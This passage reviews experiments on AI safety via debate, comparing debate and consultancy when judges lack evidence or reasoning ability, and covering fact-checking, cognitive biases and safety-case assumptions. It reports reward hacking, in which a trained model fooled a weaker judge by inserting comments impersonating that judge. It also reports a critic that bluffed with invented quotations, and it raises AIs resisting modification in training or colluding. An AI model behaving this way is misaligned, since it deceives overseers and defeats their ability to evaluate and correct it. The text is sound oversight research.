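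Nobody knows how closely a trained system's preferences match its rewards. Bergemann and colleagues say the preferences that emerge from training are often opaque, and suggest that "preferences" may be just a convenient description of consistent behavior. Their general theory allows for unknown preferences, but the designer still has to know how those preferences might vary and how the AI will respond to new rewards.

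UK AISI lists related open problems. An AI that knows it is in training may act to avoid being changed, and economic models rarely include a sender whose preferences the receiver can modify. AI systems may also be better than people at colluding or at making binding commitments, for example by showing each other their code, so the usual equilibrium concepts may be the wrong ones. Two debaters trained on exactly opposite rewards could still come to prefer the same verdict, and the guarantees for zero-sum games would then no longer apply.

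## Do debate experiments separate hidden evidence from hard reasoning?

Debate experiments only partly separate hidden evidence from hard reasoning. Debate has helped judges fairly consistently when it brings out text that they can't see. Results are less consistent when the judge sees everything but reasons less well than the debaters. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found a benefit for three of the five pairs of AI models they tested. Few researchers have varied both the information gap and the reasoning gap between judge and debaters on the same questions, so most of the evidence for this contrast comes from comparing different tasks.

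### Quoting from a hidden story

In the standard experiment on hidden evidence, two debaters read a short story and argue for different answers to a question about it. The judge sees the question, the two answers and the arguments, but not the story. The debaters may quote from the story, and a tool marks a quotation as verified if it matches the text exactly.

A verified quotation is hard evidence. The state s is the full text of the story, and M(s) contains a marked quotation for each passage in it, so a debater can leave out a passage but can't invent one. The surrounding argument is cheap talk, because a debater can write it whatever the story says. (This translation follows from the definitions and is not a published result.)

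Suppose the question is why a ship's captain turned back. Alice blames a storm and quotes "the sky had gone black". The mark proves that these words are in the story, but not that the captain cared about the weather. If the next sentence is "he had sailed through worse", Bob can quote that. Alice may also claim that the story never mentions a mutiny. No quotation can prove this, but if the story does mention one, Bob can refute her by quoting that passage.

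Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had people play all the roles. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, in which a single expert argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, note that many errors under consultancy arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. An opponent who has read the same story can bring that evidence out.

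Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Model judges reached 76% accuracy and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate. Much of that gain may come from the debaters' quotations from the story rather than from the contest between them. Elasky and colleagues point out that debate's advantage weakens when the judge can read the passage.

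Consultancy is a fairer baseline, since a consultant can quote the story too, but its results depend on how gullible the judge is. Julian Michael said in a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, that the AI judge in one earlier experiment believed the consultant about 90% of the time. A judge that did so whether or not the consultant was right would be correct only half the time. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) therefore trained both the debaters and a judge whose stated confidence matched its accuracy, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. More skillful debaters still made the judge significantly more accurate, while more skillful consultants didn't.

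When the judge has no verification tool, even the debaters' descriptions of the hidden material are cheap talk. In *Debating for Better Reasoning* (2025), the judge can't see the image and relies on what the debaters say about it. The paper acknowledges that an eloquent model could mislead the judge by describing things that aren't there.

### A judge who sees everything

In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested debate on both kinds of gap, using language models as judges that were usually weaker than the debaters. Some questions depended on a text the judge couldn't see. For others, in areas such as mathematics, coding and logic, the judge had the same material as the debaters. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on both kinds of question. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate helped when the text was hidden, but the results were mixed when the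 judge saw everything. In some of those cases, debate reduced accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model.

We would expect this pattern if debate mainly conveys information, but the tasks differ in more than what the judge can see. The answer to a question about a story may depend on one sentence, whereas a math problem may require the judge to follow a whole derivation. To isolate the effect of hiding the material, researchers would have to test the same questions with and without showing it to the judge.

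Elasky and colleagues looked more closely at what a judge needs when nothing is hidden. One model, the proposer, wrote a program or solved a visual puzzle. A critic said whether the answer was right and gave reasons, and a weaker model then judged the answer. For comparison, the proposer defended its answer without a critic. The judge's score averages its accuracy on right answers and its accuracy on wrong ones, so it can't score well by approving everything.

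| Debater and judge | Task | Change in score with a critic (points) | Judge checks the answer itself, without a critic | Judge checks the answer itself, with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) | 94–99% | 97–98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 78–88% | 91–100% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 98–100% | 100% |
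| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) | 67–82% | 16–31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 61–67% | 25–53% |

(The checking rates come from a review of transcripts in which the judge reached the right verdict.)

The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge also tested its objections. The judges that gained nothing tended to summarize the objections as testimony. If a critic names an input on which a program fails, a judge can verify the claim by tracing the program, but the claim is cheap talk if the judge doesn't do so. Neither condition held in the two unsuccessful pairs, so the experiment can't show which matters more, and five pairs are too few to establish a rule.

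The critic's first message produced all of the benefit, and later rebuttals changed almost nothing, so these tasks probably didn't need the long exchanges that let a referee decide PSPACE problems. They also didn't reproduce the difficulty people found in 2020, when neither debater could locate the flaw in an obfuscated argument.

Those debaters only followed prompts. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve math problems and to criticize solutions. The rewards came from a weaker AI judge, and no information was hidden from it. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge, for example by inserting comments that impersonated the judge. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and held up for many more training steps. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%.

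The higher peak is a small gain, but the stability matters more, because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training. An experiment with prompted debaters would miss this benefit, since nothing in it pushes them to discover the judge's weaknesses. In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) picked the best of several arguments as a substitute for training, which takes more compute. Kenton and colleagues report that adding a critic improved accuracy there too, but optimizing the critic added little.

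### Changing the evidence and the judge separately

Two forum posts come closer to a controlled comparison, though they use small models. *Quantilized Debate and Consultancy in Image Environments* isolates missing information by extending the pixel experiment of Irving and colleagues. The judge sees only 4 of an image's 36 cells. The advocates choose which cells to reveal but can't alter them, so each revealed cell is hard evidence.

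One judge had learned from randomly chosen cells and never adapted to the advocates. As a consultant got better at choosing cells to persuade this judge, the accuracy of the answers it argued for fell by 3.1% to 22.8%, depending on the images. The accuracy of debate's answers stayed about the same. But when the judge learned from cells the advocates chose, consultancy did about as well as debate. In one test on handwritten digits, these judges were right 95.8% of the time with a consultant and 92.3% of the time in the best version of debate.

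This fits the economists' theorems well. A judge that treats selected evidence as a random sample resembles the naive arbitrator, who needs opposed advocates. A judge that has learned how advocates select evidence resembles the skeptical buyer, who can manage with one. (The comparison is an interpretation of the results, not something the experiment set out to test.)

*Limited Verification Can Hurt Debate Oversight* varies both gaps. The debaters read descriptions of fictional continents, so no judge could already know the answers. The debaters were copies of a 70-billion-parameter model, and the judge was either the same model or an 8-billion-parameter one. The judge could ask a fact-checker a fixed number of questions about whether the text supported a claim.

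| Fact checks allowed | Dishonest debater wins, larger judge | Dishonest debater wins, smaller judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | Not tested |

Switching to the larger judge cut dishonest wins by at least 12 percentage points at every level where both took part. A few fact checks made both judges worse. The smaller judge often confirmed a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater and then trusted that side. The larger judge was misled more by the fact-checker's own mistakes, such as rejecting a true statement. In an economic model, extra facts about a finished debate can't hurt the judge on average, because she knows exactly how much each one proves.

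In the first row, the larger judge had no fact checks and saw only cheap talk, yet it was wrong just 1.9% of the time. If both debaters had said whatever was most likely to persuade it, the judge should have had to guess. Either the dishonest debater argued badly or the wrong answers were easy to recognize, so these debaters weren't the strategic advocates that both theories describe.

### Judges who already know the answer

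A judge's accuracy after a debate may reflect what the judge already knew. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) therefore asked judges to answer before and after reading a debate. The questions were about little-known scientific and technological developments, and no text was hidden from the judges.

Human judges improved from 41% to 58% after a debate, while those who dealt with a consultant went from 51% to 49%. Among the model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though the fall wasn't statistically significant. A judge that starts at 85% has little room to improve, so the model results are weak evidence about whether debate can close a large gap in reasoning.

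The human result is encouraging but weaker than it looks. By design, about half the judges began with a false belief about the topic. The debate group started below 50%, so even random answers the second time would have improved its score, and 58% isn't far above chance. The judges mostly lacked facts, though Carro and colleagues describe the gap between judges and debaters as one of capability. The judges had no tool to verify the debaters' claims, so they had to go by plausibility.

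*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) reports that judges do better in debates as their general ability rises. Prior knowledge complicates this result too, because the questions came from TruthfulQA, a public test about common misconceptions, and more capable judges probably already knew more of the answers.

### Are people reliable at the leaves?

The theorems assume that the judge gets the last step of a debate right, however the debate reaches it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) makes this assumption explicit. It outlines how a developer might argue that an AI research agent is safe because debate has trained it to be honest. The argument requires "good human input", meaning that human judgments, or a model's imitation of them, reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions that arise.

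Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to cancel out during training, so they focus on systematic ones. The developer would have to show that people's systematic errors are limited and that the model imitating them adds few of its own. Trial debates in fields such as math could measure people's systematic errors against known answers, but the results might not apply to questions whose answers aren't known. Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case to establish.

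Even correct judgments at the leaves may not be enough, because a debater could use a word in different senses in different sub-claims. A judge who sees only one leaf wouldn't notice.

Few experiments have directly tested people as judges at the leaves of a debate. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc describe a 2020 experiment in which Saunders and colleagues showed each judge only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc also analyze a review that rejects a claim at the first failed check. If a person carries out each check correctly 95% of the time and the AI always answers adequately, the analysis guarantees only about a 60% chance that a true claim survives ten checks. Errors don't accumulate this way in a debate that ends at one leaf, but its verdict depends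 on a single judgment.

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan et al., 2026) tested how people judge whole debates. Each of the 369 participants read a debate about who was guilty in a detective story they hadn't seen. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical device such as jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. These devices shifted verdicts toward the side using them by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not that side was right. Liu and colleagues had kept only debates in which the device swayed at least one AI judge, so a typical device might have a smaller effect. But training debaters would also favor whatever sways the judge.

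Participants were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the true culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. This difference may come from the stories rather than the order, because there were only four stories and each had a fixed order. Among participants who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Focusing on physical evidence may improve judgment, or better judges may be more likely to focus on it.

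Adding judges doesn't necessarily correct an error they all share. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, panels of seven copies of the same model were not significantly more accurate than panels of three.

AI judges can also fail on checks that require almost no reasoning. Kenton and colleagues had to limit the length of critiques because the critic otherwise won almost every debate by writing at length. When they weakened the judge further by turning off its private reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words, the critic learned to bluff. It invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the other side had misread the problem, and the judge often believed it. The judge had all the information it needed, since it could see the solution. A simple program could have checked the quotations against the text, as the tool in the hidden-story experiments does. Letting the other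 side reply partly made up for the judge's weakness, although the replies also relied on capital letters and accusations.
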